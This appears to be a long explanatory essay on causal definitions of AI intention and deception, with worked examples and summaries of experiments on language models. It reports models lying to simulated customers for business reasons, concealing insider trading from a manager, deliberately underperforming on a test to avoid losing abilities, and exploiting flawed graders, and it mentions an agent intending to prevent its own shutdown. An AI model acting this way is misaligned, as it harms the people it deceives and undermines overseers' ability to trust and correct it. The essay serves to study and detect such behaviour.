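The last row compares showing people addictive content with showing them what they like. Both produce exactly the same watch time, so watch time can't be the recommender's reason for preferring one to the other. Someone who suspects the recommender of hooking its users to increase watch time will want to compare addictive content with something else.

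Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had introduced reference sets because comparing an action with every alternative can give the wrong result. In one of their examples, a man can save George, save both Tom and Jim, or do nothing. Saving Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and any rescue costs him 1 in trouble. Saving George is therefore worth 9 to him and saving the other two is worth 8.5, so he saves George. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends only to save George. If it also contains the morally better action of saving Tom and Jim, he intends to keep his shoes clean as well.

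In another example, a philanthropist supports five schools and four clinics instead of two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either program costs 1 to run, so the first gives him 8 and the second gives him 6. If five schools were helped under either program, the second would give him 9 and he would switch. If instead four clinics were helped under either program, the second would give him 5 and he would not switch. He therefore intends to help only the schools when his choice is compared with every alternative, but intends to help both the schools and the clinics when it is compared with doing nothing. The second result is the one we would expect.

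Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the reference set contain the default action, the socially best action, or both, and accept that people may disagree about the choice. Ward and colleagues keep the reference set but give no rule for choosing it. The lack of a rule is tolerable when explaining why an agent preferred one thing to another, but it is more of a problem in a trial, where prosecution and defense could each choose a reference set that suits their case.

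### More hard cases

Ward and colleagues also consider a viewer who falls asleep with the app running, which the recommender counts as watching. The recommender can't affect whether this happens, so a guarantee adds nothing and the recommender does not intend this outcome. The 2018 definition can give the opposite answer. If the sleeping viewer earns the recommender more than anyone awake, that is the best outcome it thinks possible. By that definition, the recommender then intends the one outcome it can't influence and does not intend to make people watch while awake.

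Suppose a robot surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery, and the operation works one time in ten. If the patient were also to survive without surgery in the settings where the operation works, not operating would be just as good, so the robot intends the patient to survive in those settings. In the other settings the patient dies either way, so the robot does not intend the death. The same reasoning covers failed attempts. A gunman who misses intended his victim's death in the settings where the shot would have hit.

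In a case that philosophers have debated since the 1960s, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Ward and colleagues avoid the conclusion that Louis intended this killing by treating the SCIM as a model of Louis's beliefs. Louis believes the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, and he has no reason to want the pedestrian dead.

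Suppose instead that Louis recognizes his uncle in the road, and the shock makes him lose control and swerve. His beliefs are now correct, and Louis would be just as happy to brake if his uncle were going to die anyway. If the modeler treats the swerve as a decision, Louis intends the death by the definition, although he never chose to hit anyone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a climber holding a companion on a rope is so upset by the thought of letting go that he lets go by accident. They reply that the action was not intentional because the climber had no alternative at that moment. That seems right, but it means the modeler must already know which movements were choices.

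The 2018 definition also fails in a known example credited to Sander Beckers. A student studies for an exam at a cost of 1. Good grades are worth 10 to her, and they will also get her a job worth another 10, so studying earns her 19. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, and she would get 20 without studying. If only the job were guaranteed, she would get just 10 without studying. The grades alone are therefore sufficient, and the job is not in any smallest set, so by the definition she does not intend to get the job.

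Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this problem by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring. Guaranteeing both the accomplishment and the job gives the student a utility of 20, and neither is enough alone, so she intends both. The 2024 definition has the same problem if the diagram puts all her utility in one node, but it gives the right answer if grades and the job have separate utility nodes, because the node for grades then plays the same role as the extra variable. Most modelers would regard the choice of whether to split the utility node as a matter of convenience.

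### Intended outcomes and their causes

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. They take the term "actual cause" from Halpern's earlier work. Roughly, a decision is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and a different decision would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other facts held as they were. Holding other facts fixed matters when there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have broken it if she hadn't. Suzy's throw is still an actual cause, because the bottle would have survived if she hadn't thrown and Billy still hadn't either.

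The proof of the theorem relies on the set of settings being as small as possible. If the outcome in some setting would have been the same under the reference policy, guaranteeing it in that setting changes nothing. The setting could then be dropped, so the set was not minimal. An agent therefore can't intend anything it believes it has no influence over.

This argument doesn't need to hold other facts fixed, so it proves something stronger than the theorem, namely that an agent can intend only outcomes that would have been different under the reference policy. That gives questionable results when a backup would have brought about the same outcome. In an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith while a third man, Black, stands ready to make Jones shoot Smith if Jones doesn't poison him. If Jones is certain of this, then in his model Smith dies whatever he does. By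 the 2024 definition he therefore does not intend Smith's death, though a court would probably disagree. The modeler could add a variable for whether Smith dies of poison, which does depend on Jones, but Jones would intend that only if he cared how Smith died.

### Intention and control incentives

The graph alone can rule out an intention. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome of a variable only if a directed path leads from its decision through that variable to its utility. They also prove that on any graph with such a path, some choice of functions and probabilities makes the agent intend an outcome of the variable. This is the same criterion as for an instrumental control incentive, and it lets the definition cover means as well as ends. For example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, to operate the espresso machine and, if someone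 might switch it off before it finishes, to prevent that.

Control incentives still differ from intentions. A control incentive is a property of the decision problem and exists only if every optimal policy has it, whereas an intention belongs to the policy the agent actually follows, even a poor one, and concerns one outcome in particular settings. A control incentive can also exist when the agent's effect on a variable hurts the agent, as with the recommender whose polarized users clicked less, but the agent would not intend that effect.

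They can also differ when the effect helps the agent. In the invented example of political posts, suppose that polarization only makes users less likely to click apolitical posts. Guaranteeing polarization then can't raise an apolitical post above the 0.6 clicks it already gets, which is below the 0.82 for a political post. The recommender therefore does not intend to polarize anyone, even though polarization is its only reason to show political posts.

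The definition goes wrong here because polarized users are valuable to the recommender only in combination with political posts. If the polarization is guaranteed but the post changes, the benefit disappears. The test for an instrumental control incentive keeps the post the same and changes only the opinion, so it detects the effect. For a designer worried about manipulation, this older concept is safer in such a case.

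### What lawyers mean by intent

Ward and colleagues argue that their definition meets most of the seven requirements that Hal Ashton proposed in 2022 for a legal definition of intent that applies to algorithms. For example, under their definition an agent can intend an unlikely result, and an agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means.

The 2024 definition does not cover what lawyers call indirect or oblique intent. Someone who blows up a plane to collect insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the passengers, even if their deaths do nothing for him. Under the definition, he does not intend their deaths, just as Bob does not intend to destroy Alice's car. Ward and colleagues chose this limit deliberately. A regulator who adopted the definition would need a separate rule for harms that an agent foresees and accepts, which may be the most common harms from systems that pursue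 clicks or profit.

Ordinary usage doesn't settle the matter either. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) notes that common-law countries often leave intent undefined and rely on jurors to share an intuitive concept. Psychologists have found biases in that concept. Most famously, people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful. The paper uses a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, in which a person intends a result if they want it, believe their action might cause it, and act because of that belief. It is hard to say whether a system that learned by trial and error, without a model of its environment, has such a belief. The 2024 subjective definition has the same problem because it requires the agent's own causal model.

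### Inferring intention from behavior

Nobody can yet read a causal model out of a large neural network reliably, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral definition. It uses a policy oracle, which is a map from each intervention on the environment to the policy the agent would then adopt. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the environment and $\Gamma$ the oracle, the agent's usual policy is $\pi = \Gamma(\mathcal{M})$. The agent behaviorally intends an outcome if guaranteeing it makes the agent change its policy:

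$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi \mid \mathbf{W}}}).$$

As before, $\mathbf{Y}$ and the sets of settings must be as small as possible. The observer doesn't need to know the agent's utility or beliefs. The model $\mathcal{M}$ now describes the actual world rather than the agent's view of it.

The two definitions agree under two conditions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that its policy maximizes its expected utility under every intervention. It must also choose the reference policy unless another policy is strictly better, so that it abandons its old policy when the two are tied. Optimality is needed for one direction. Suppose the observer guarantees an outcome and the agent switches to another policy. Its old policy would still have the same expected utility as before, because the guaranteed outcomes are the ones it already produced. An optimal agent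 would not switch to something worse, so the new policy must be at least as good, which is the subjective condition. The other direction needs the tie-breaking rule, because without it an agent might keep its old policy even with no reason left to do so.

Real systems meet these conditions only approximately. Ward and colleagues support the approximation with a theorem that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it adapts well enough to changes in that environment. They also concede that the behavioral definition could attribute intentions to anything that adapts. A thermostat would qualify, since it turns off the heating if the room is going to be warm anyway.

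### CoinRun and GPT-4

The first tests used systems from 2022 and 2023. CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs to the right to collect a coin. In other researchers' earlier experiments, an agent that had always found the coin at the far end of the level learned to run to the end and ignore the coin. When the researchers placed a coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behavior. A second agent, which had trained with coins in many places, stopped running to the end once a coin was in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin. They did not check whether the first agent intended the coin as part of some larger set of outcomes, because testing every set would be infeasible.

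They then tried the method on GPT-4 by adding a sentence to a prompt. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the definition, it had intended the user to seek help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting when the user mentioned bananas, but not when the user mentioned apples. When it was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then "banana".

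In the last test, the behavioral definition implied that GPT-4 had intended to teach a user how to make the explosive C-4, a conclusion few would accept. GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making C-4 when the user asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The outcome counted as intended because GPT-4 behaved differently when the user's knowledge of how to make C-4 was guaranteed.

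Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named the explosive, just as Louis did not connect the pedestrian with his uncle. Or it may have understood the text from the start, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. They suggest that if the second explanation is right, teaching the user may have been intentional after all. It seems more likely that the test failed because the sentence added to guarantee an outcome also mentioned a bomb.

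Earlier demonstrations of the method used only a few prompts each. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned it into multiple-choice tests for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. A typical question described a user with a headache. A model counted as intending to help if it suggested something helpful, such as a painkiller, and switched to a different helpful suggestion when told that the user had already taken one. The largest models had nearly perfect scores, and the smallest had the lowest. No model was consistent in choosing unethical means, such as spreading rumors about a boss to get the boss's job, when the goal required them and avoiding them otherwise.

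High scores on the first test are weak evidence of an intention to help. Any model that has learned not to give redundant advice would pass, whether or not the user's relief influenced its choice. GPT-4 also wrote the questions, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes GPT-4's own results partly circular.

### Tests on newer models

By 2025 researchers had a practical reason to want to know an agent's intentions. A coding agent that puts a bug in the software that monitors it may be scheming or may have made a mistake, and the two call for different responses. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare such cases to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe something, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. Seeing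 whether it gives up when the owner is plainly skeptical would help distinguish the two. Smith and colleagues recommend similar experiments on language models, but warn that changing the prompt may alter what the model believes or start it playing a role, which is a general form of the problem with the C-4 test.

Aditya and Gerson ran many such experiments in *Why Did My Model Do That*. In one, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email for a company in Myanmar. It came across a document showing that the company's main client used its product to monitor ethnic minorities. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the investors. Aditya and Gerson then changed the prompt to remove possible reasons for the warning. Replacing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate to 35%. Stating that the investors would not lose money, which comes closest to guaranteeing an outcome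 in Ward's sense, lowered it only to 54%. Removing several reasons together lowered it to about 3%.

Like Alice's donation, the model's behavior has several contributing reasons, and much of it remains when one is removed. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden by itself only reduced warnings from 65% to 59% of runs. Once the other main reasons were gone, the same change reduced them from 19% to 3%. Testing one outcome at a time would have missed this larger effect, so the part of the 2024 definition about sets of outcomes matters in practice. However, these experiments did not use the formal definition. They measured changes in how often the model acted, whereas under the definition behavior either changes or does not.

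In another experiment, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a mathematics test after reading that developers would erase some of its abilities if it scored above 50%. Aditya and Gerson concluded that nearly all of this behavior came from confusion about whether the user wanted it to fail, which was often evident in R1's written reasoning. When they added a sentence saying that the goal was to measure its maximum ability, R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. More thorough changes to the prompt reduced this to 6.3%. If they had stopped after the first intervention, they might have concluded that R1 intended to protect itself.

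*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper, uses six environments of this kind. Because nobody knows the models' true motives, its standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments. It finds that frontier models are strategic when they exploit flaws in how their work is graded, while weaker models are not.

Another way to test whether a model intended an outcome is to ask it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted an out-of-place word into a model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. But if the researchers added a representation of the word to the model's earlier internal activity, it said it had meant the word and sometimes invented a reason. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on the text, but the researchers could also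 make it claim an intention it had never had.

### Whose intention it is

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment to the 2024 test. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trading system that had used an inside tip and then had to report to a manager. The manager either knew nothing about the trade beyond the report or had already learned about the tip. The 2024 test would guarantee that she stayed ignorant whatever the model wrote, while Shkolnikov's second condition ensures that she already knows, but either change breaks the link between the report and what she believes.

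Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points stronger when the manager did not already know, and Qwen's was 13 points stronger. Shkolnikov measured the probabilities the models gave to each answer, so random choice between answers can't explain the difference. But the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, and 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones.

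Even so, Shkolnikov does not conclude that the models had an intention of their own. The role came from the prompt, the objective could have come from it too, and the strategy may have come from training data. He cites Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely makes sense of an action and the reason for which someone acted, which must help cause the action. In an exploratory comparison, telling the model that its objective was to maximize returns increased concealment even when concealment would lose money. The motive an observer infers from the prompt may therefore not be the one that caused the behavior.

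Under the 2024 definition, an agent can intend an outcome even if its goal came from someone else. This seems right, since a hired killer intends a death that someone else wanted. An actor playing a killer, however convincing, does not intend anyone's death. To tell whether a language model is more like the killer or the actor, a researcher would have to find out whether the model treats the people in its prompt as real, and none of these tests establishes that.

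## When an agent deceives

An agent can intend to influence someone without deceiving them, as a shopkeeper does by offering a discount. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), the standard philosophical view is that deception means intentionally causing a false belief. Misleading someone by accident is not deception, and a line in a play can be false without being a lie.

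In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt turned this idea into a formal definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. The definition adds that the deceiver must not hold the false belief itself. As *Unmasking the Shadows of AI* (2024) explains, this covers deceivers who are unsure or ignorant of the truth, as well as those who know it. The definition was part of a wider effort to model ethical concepts with causal diagrams. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) lists deception, fairness and harm among those concepts.

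Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition as three conditions. Agent $S$ deceives agent $T$ about a proposition $\phi$ if:

1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision;
2. $T$ believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false;
3. $S$ does not believe $\phi$.

Intention works here much as it did for Bob and his garage, in that $S$ would have done just as well with another policy if $T$'s decision had been guaranteed.

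### Reading belief from behavior

We can apply these conditions to a machine without claiming anything about what goes on inside it. An agent believes $\phi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\phi$ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that $\phi$ is false. For example, a commuter who leaves her umbrella at home believes it won't rain if she would have taken the umbrella had she learned that it would. Someone who never carries an umbrella doesn't show any belief about the weather by leaving without one.

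*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports two results about this kind of belief from the 2023 paper. An agent can't hold a false belief about something it directly observes, and it can't believe a proposition and its negation at once. The second result follows from the definition, because an agent that believed both would have to act as it would on observing $\phi$ and also as it would on observing the negation of $\phi$, but believing $\phi$ requires those two actions to differ.

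The test for belief is also why the definition needs a game with two agents. In a model with one agent, everything except that agent's decision follows a fixed function. A buyer modeled this way would have a fixed reaction to the seller's words, and the model would not show what she would do if she inspected the goods herself. The 2023 definition uses a structural causal game, which extends the SCIM to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. Their policies form a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

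### A seller and a buyer

Suppose a man is selling a used car for $10,000. He knows whether the car is sound, but the buyer doesn't. She values a sound car at $12,000 and a faulty one at $5,000, and she knows that 90% of such cars are sound. A false statement costs the seller $1,000 on average in complaints. He always says that the car is sound, and she buys unless he says it is faulty. These invented figures give the following gains, in thousands of dollars:

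| Car | What the seller says | What the buyer does | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | Buys | 10 | 2 |
| Faulty | Sound | Buys | 9 | −5 |
| Faulty | Faulty | Declines | 0 | 0 |

Neither the seller nor the buyer can do better by changing strategy alone. The seller earns 9 by lying about a faulty car and nothing by admitting the fault. The buyer gains 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3 on average by buying.

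Suppose the car is faulty. The buyer acts as she would if she had seen that it was sound, and she would have declined if she had seen the fault. She therefore falsely believes that it is sound.

We can check the seller's intention by comparing his policy with an honest one. Lying earns him 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9 on average, while honesty earns 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the buyer were going to buy the faulty car whatever he said, honesty would earn him 10, and he would prefer to be honest. He lies because it gets her to buy the faulty car, so he intends her to buy it.

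The remaining condition is that the seller does not believe the car is sound. He knows it is faulty, but he says the same thing about every car, so by the behavioral test he has no belief about this one. The condition still holds, because it requires only that he not believe the car is sound. All three conditions are met, so the seller deceives the buyer.

The example also raises a doubt about the definition. In equilibrium the buyer knows the seller's policy, so she learns nothing from his assurance and still thinks the car has a 90% chance of being sound. She is taking a reasonable gamble, but the behavioral test treats her as though she were certain. One could reply that the seller still withheld a warning that an honest seller would have given, though that is a weaker complaint than that he fooled her.

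The buyer's willingness to gamble also limits how common the lie can be. If fewer than five in seven cars were sound, she would lose money on average by buying, so she would refuse to buy from a seller who praised every car.

### Mistakes, half-truths and silence

Suppose an honest seller passes on whatever his mechanic reports, and the mechanic has missed the fault. The seller says that the car is sound, but he would have said otherwise if he had known of the fault. He therefore believes what he says, so he is wrong but doesn't deceive the buyer.

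A dishonest seller who gets the same mistaken report is harder to classify. He would have praised the car whatever the report said, so his words again show no belief. He did not intend the purchase if his policy is compared with an honest one, because an honest seller with this report would have said the same thing and made the same sale. But if the comparison is a policy of calling every car faulty, he did intend the purchase and counts as a deceiver. The honest policy seems the better comparison, but as with intention in general, the definition does not specify which to use.

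Statements that are true but misleading cause no such trouble. A seller might say that the car passed its inspection in March and leave out that the gearbox failed in May. None of the three conditions requires $S$'s words to be false, so he deceives the buyer just as the liar does. Starace and Soule built a game character that misleads in this way. It infers what a player wants, then gives advice that suits a different goal. They tested it on language models that simulated players with 36 behavioral profiles. They report that 95.8% of the successful deceptions used misdirection instead of false statements. The character changed the players' behavior by 7.3 percentage points overall, and by 15.1 points among players who liked to explore.

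A seller can also deceive by staying silent. If he never mentions faults, the buyer will assume the car is sound and buy it. Compared with a policy of disclosing faults, he intends her to buy it. It doesn't matter that she thought the car was sound before they met, because the first condition concerns her decision, not where her belief came from.

This feature of the first condition also leads to a wrong result. Suppose a seller knows nothing about the gearbox and says nothing about it. He first asks $11,500, which is more than the buyer will pay for a car that is probably sound, and then drops the price to $11,000. She accepts, and the car turns out to be faulty. He intended the purchase, since he would have kept the higher price if she were going to buy anyway. She falsely believed the car was sound, and he had no belief about the gearbox. He meets all three conditions, although he only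 offered a discount. The informal definition avoids this mistake because it requires him to have caused her false belief, and she would have thought the car was sound at either price.

In the last case, the seller lies to a scrap dealer who wants the car only for its metal. She would buy it in any condition, so by the behavioral test she has no belief about whether it is sound, and he can't intend a purchase that would have happened anyway. He has therefore lied without deceiving her, though most people would say he tried to. The definition in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) includes such cases because it comes from a psychological definition that counts any deliberate attempt to deceive, "whether successful or not".

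### Leaving intention out

Biologists say that a harmless fly with a wasp's stripes deceives birds, though the fly intends nothing. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to machines in their survey, *AI Deception*. They call a signal deceptive if it leads the receiver to take an action that benefits or could benefit the sender, the action is a reasonable response to what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from what the sender believes.

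The main argument for judging deception by its effects rather than by intent is practical. Researchers disagree about whether an AI system can have intentions. Some use a model's written reasoning as evidence of what it intends, but that text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Effects on a receiver are easier to observe, and the person misled suffers the same harm whether or not the system intended to deceive them.

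This definition could count lucky errors as deception. For example, a chatbot that invents an impressive reference may please its user and get a better rating. The survey excludes such cases using three signs of strategy: the false signal becomes more likely when it is more useful to the sender, it recurs reliably in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver does. The first sign is similar to the 2023 test of intention, since both concern whether behavior depends on what the agent stands to gain, so the two accounts agree on many cases.

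The behavioral test and the survey's account classify habits differently. A customer-service bot might learn during training to tell people "I have passed this to a manager", even though no manager exists, because customers who heard this gave it high ratings. It might then say this in every conversation, even when it knows that nobody will rate the answer. Guaranteeing a good rating would not change what the bot says, so by the behavioral test it does not intend to get one. By the survey's account it may still deceive, because training selected the phrase for its effect on customers. The survey's account seems more useful to a regulator who wants to protect those customers. The bot's developers also need to know about intention, because they could probably train away a fixed phrase with a few examples, whereas a system that lies to reach a goal may find another lie.

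The survey also relies on mental states more than its argument suggests, because its third condition refers to the sender's belief. Suppose our seller wrongly thinks that a sound car is faulty, and tells the buyer it is sound. The survey's formal definition counts this as deception because the buyer's belief differs from the seller's. The 2023 definition does not, because the buyer's belief is true. Elsewhere the survey describes receivers as acting on "objectively false beliefs", which would also rule out deception here.

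Other researchers want a stricter definition. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming AI to the ape-language studies of the 1960s and 1970s, whose enthusiastic researchers read too much into the animals' behavior. It argues that a deceiver must privately have an accurate view of the facts, and that researchers should be cautious with the word "deception" if they can't show this. It praises the 2023 paper's careful definition, which doesn't have this requirement. A seller who assures a buyer that the gearbox is fine without ever having looked at it can be a deceiver by the 2023 definition, but is only reckless by the stricter one.

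### What the experiments measure

Sahbane and colleagues checked all three conditions by computer in two small games. In the first, a player who is usually strong but sometimes weak can defend or retreat, and an opponent wants to attack only if the player is weak. An ordinary learning agent always defended, so when it was weak, it deceived the opponent. They then trained an agent with a path-specific objective that removed its influence on the opponent's decision. This agent defended when strong and retreated when weak.

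In the second game, the agent knows a number and the other player bets on it. The agent usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. The path-specific agent learned nothing, because influencing the other player was its only way to gain anything. A different method, which worked in both games, started from a policy known to be safe and switched to a better one only if it passed the check for deception. The check goes through every possible setting, which is feasible in a toy game but probably not in a realistic one.

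Nobody has done the same for language models. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) cites the 2023 definition but deliberately leaves the model's beliefs out of its own. Other studies measure one condition and approximate or omit the rest:

- **The listener's belief.** *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) measures how far a listener's beliefs end up from the truth. This matched people's judgments of deception better than four earlier measures did.
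- **The speaker's belief.** *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asks models how likely their own answers are to be true, and compares this with how confident they are in defending them. The study warns that such ratings don't directly establish what a model believes.
- **The speaker's gain.** *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts a false message as deceptive if it would help the model follow its instructions when a trusting reader acted on it. No reader has to be taken in.

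*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) cites the 2023 definition and comes closer to testing all of it. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, has 112 customer-service cases in eight areas, such as airline refunds and rental deposits. In 64 of them, the company owes the customer something. The model first answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and the researchers score a conversation for deception only if that answer is correct. The model then reads a private note that gives it a business reason to refuse, and talks to a simulated customer. The note does not instruct the model to lie, although the prompt in a separate condition does.

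On average, the 18 models tested lied in about a quarter of conversations when they had only an incentive to lie and in 69% when told to lie. With only an incentive, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never lied and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash lied to distrustful customers 9% of the time when it had only an incentive and 88% of the time when told to lie.

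Under the 2023 definition, a lie is deception only if the customer believes it. The simulated customers could look up the company's policy, and distrustful ones did so more often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied about equally often to trusting and distrustful customers, but its lies succeeded 47% of the time with trusting customers and 15% with distrustful ones. Multiplying the rate of lying by the rate of success gives a rough estimate that it deceived trusting customers in 25% of conversations and distrustful ones in 8%. A developer probably wants to know how the model behaves, and counting lies measures that better, because the number of deceptions also depends on how gullible the listeners are.

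The benchmark does not test intention in the 2023 sense. To test for it, the researchers could tell the model that the company will keep the money whatever the customer hears, and see whether the model then tells the truth.

### Whether a model has beliefs to contradict

KnownLieBench also assumes that a model which knows the right answer before the conversation still believes it during the conversation. Smith and colleagues warn that a new prompt may change a model's beliefs or start it playing a role, and this applies here too. A model might "know" under one prompt that a refund is due and, under the next, speak as a company agent who believes it is not.

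Shkolnikov, whose stock-trading experiment was discussed under intention, also tested whether models' later answers reveal their earlier states. He told two models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. The models could not have made a choice earlier, because the text up to that point was the same in every run. When the prompt named the secret choice, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%.

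Shkolnikov uses this result to criticize *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, which tries to find deception that no prompt has encouraged. That study asks models whether one person can contact another under a set of rules, then asks an easier version of the question to find out what the model really believed. If the answers conflict, it treats the first as a possible lie. Shkolnikov objects that the second answer shows only what the model favors after reading the second question, and that the first may have been an ordinary mistake on a harder problem.

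Some evidence suggests that models have beliefs stable enough for the definition to apply. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a single underlying belief could explain a model's different outputs, including choices in settings that the researchers had not used to infer the belief. It concluded that attributing beliefs to models can be useful for prediction, though a skeptic could accept every result and still refuse to say that models have beliefs. In an earlier experiment, summarized in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), Ward and others trained models to answer truthfully except on one topic, such as fruit. Larger models answered reworded questions more consistently and were better at confining their falsehoods to the chosen topic.

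### Borrowed objectives

Shkolnikov also describes a machine that prints a statement by tossing two coins. The first coin determines whether it will trade on inside information, and the second determines whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it prints that it will trade and will not admit it. Under the 2023 definition, this is correctly not deception, even though it looks like a plan to deceive. The second coin's result does not depend on what anyone will believe, so guaranteeing the listener's reaction would not change how the coins land.

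Language models can produce false statements by chance in a similar way, because they usually pick each word at random from several likely ones. Shkolnikov asked questions about records that the models had just read. When his settings made a false answer possible, about one answer in five was false even though the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

His more radical claim is that even when misleading the listener does affect what the model prefers to say, none of the designs he tested shows a deceptive objective to be the model's own. He knows of no other experiment that does. In another version of the trading experiment, he used three prompts. The first gave the model only the role of a trading system. The second added the goal of protecting its gains and a warning that it would lose them if its report named a secret source. The third also explained how to mislead the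 manager. Adding this tactic made Gemma's preference for concealment 48 percentage points stronger than the goal alone did, and Qwen's 24 points stronger. Any preference for concealment that remained without the tactic could have come from training data.

Under the 2023 definition, it doesn't matter if the agent's objective came from outside, just as it didn't matter that the hired killer's goal came from someone else. The people an agent deceives need protection either way. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit also allows the objective to come from outside, but he denies that deceit alone shows agency, by which he means behavior driven by the system's own objective.

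The distinction matters in practice because a developer can remove a deceptive goal that comes from the prompt by changing the prompt, while a model with a lasting goal of its own could hide it throughout testing. But Shkolnikov sets a standard that may be impossible to meet. He points out that training and input together determine what a model does, apart from random choices between words, so an outside source can always explain its behavior. The same reasoning would cast doubt on whether people own their goals, since those come from genes and upbringing. An experiment could more usefully test whether a model keeps pursuing the same deceptive goal across many prompts that neither mention nor suggest it.

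### Deciding which research is dangerous

Starace and colleagues use the 2023 definition differently, in a set of safety rules. The European Union's AI Act bans some deceptive systems but exempts research, and they propose four risk levels for such research, modeled on those for laboratories that handle germs. If a project's system meets the definition, reviewers score the project from 1 to 4 on how many ethical principles misuse could violate, how severe and how reversible the harm would be, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable those people are. The highest score sets the level. At levels 3 and 4, researchers who build a deceptive capability must also develop ways to detect and counter it.

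The paper classifies eight published projects and its own. It puts a program that bluffs at Liar's Poker at level 1, its own game character at level 2, and a system that drafts amendments to real bills while hiding which company would benefit at level 4. The paper uses the 2023 definition because reviewers can test it by changing a system's inputs, and because it covers misleading statements that are literally true. The definition also separates deception from persuasion, in which the speaker acts as though the claim is true.

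In adapting the definition to algorithms, they changed the third condition to require that the algorithm's behavior "would differ if φ were actually true". Read literally, this would exclude some of the simplest kinds of lying. The used-car seller does not meet the condition, since he would say the same thing about a sound car. Neither would a program that praised every product it sold, unless reviewers also looked at something else it did, such as the prices it would accept.

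Starace and colleagues also judge intention by a system's design: a system intends an outcome if producing that outcome is the reason for its structure. This criterion works for a game character built to mislead players, but less well for a language model that learns to deceive without anyone planning it. They themselves regard such unplanned deception as a major danger. To judge whether such a model intends to deceive, reviewers would have to test the trained system.

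## How to find the agents in a system

The definitions of incentives, intention and deception all require a diagram whose decision and utility nodes are already labelled. In 2019 Paul Christiano privately questioned whether researchers could rely on such diagrams, because a reasonable-looking choice of labels can hide an obvious incentive.

The puzzle concerns actor-critic, a design in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. In the simplest case, the actor makes a single choice, $A$, which affects the state of the world, $S$, and $S$ determines the reward, $R$. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action. $Q$ is the list of these predictions, and $Y$ is the prediction for the action the actor takes. The critic's utility is $-(R-Y)^2$, which is highest when this prediction is right. The actor has learned to prefer high-scoring actions, but it doesn't use the scores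 when it acts, so no arrow runs from $Q$ to $A$.

Since the actor only follows the critic's advice, a modeler might draw the actor's action as a chance node and treat the critic as the only agent. The critic's decision $Q$ then affects its utility only through $Y$, with no path through the state or the reward, so by the graphical criterion the system has no instrumental control incentive on either.

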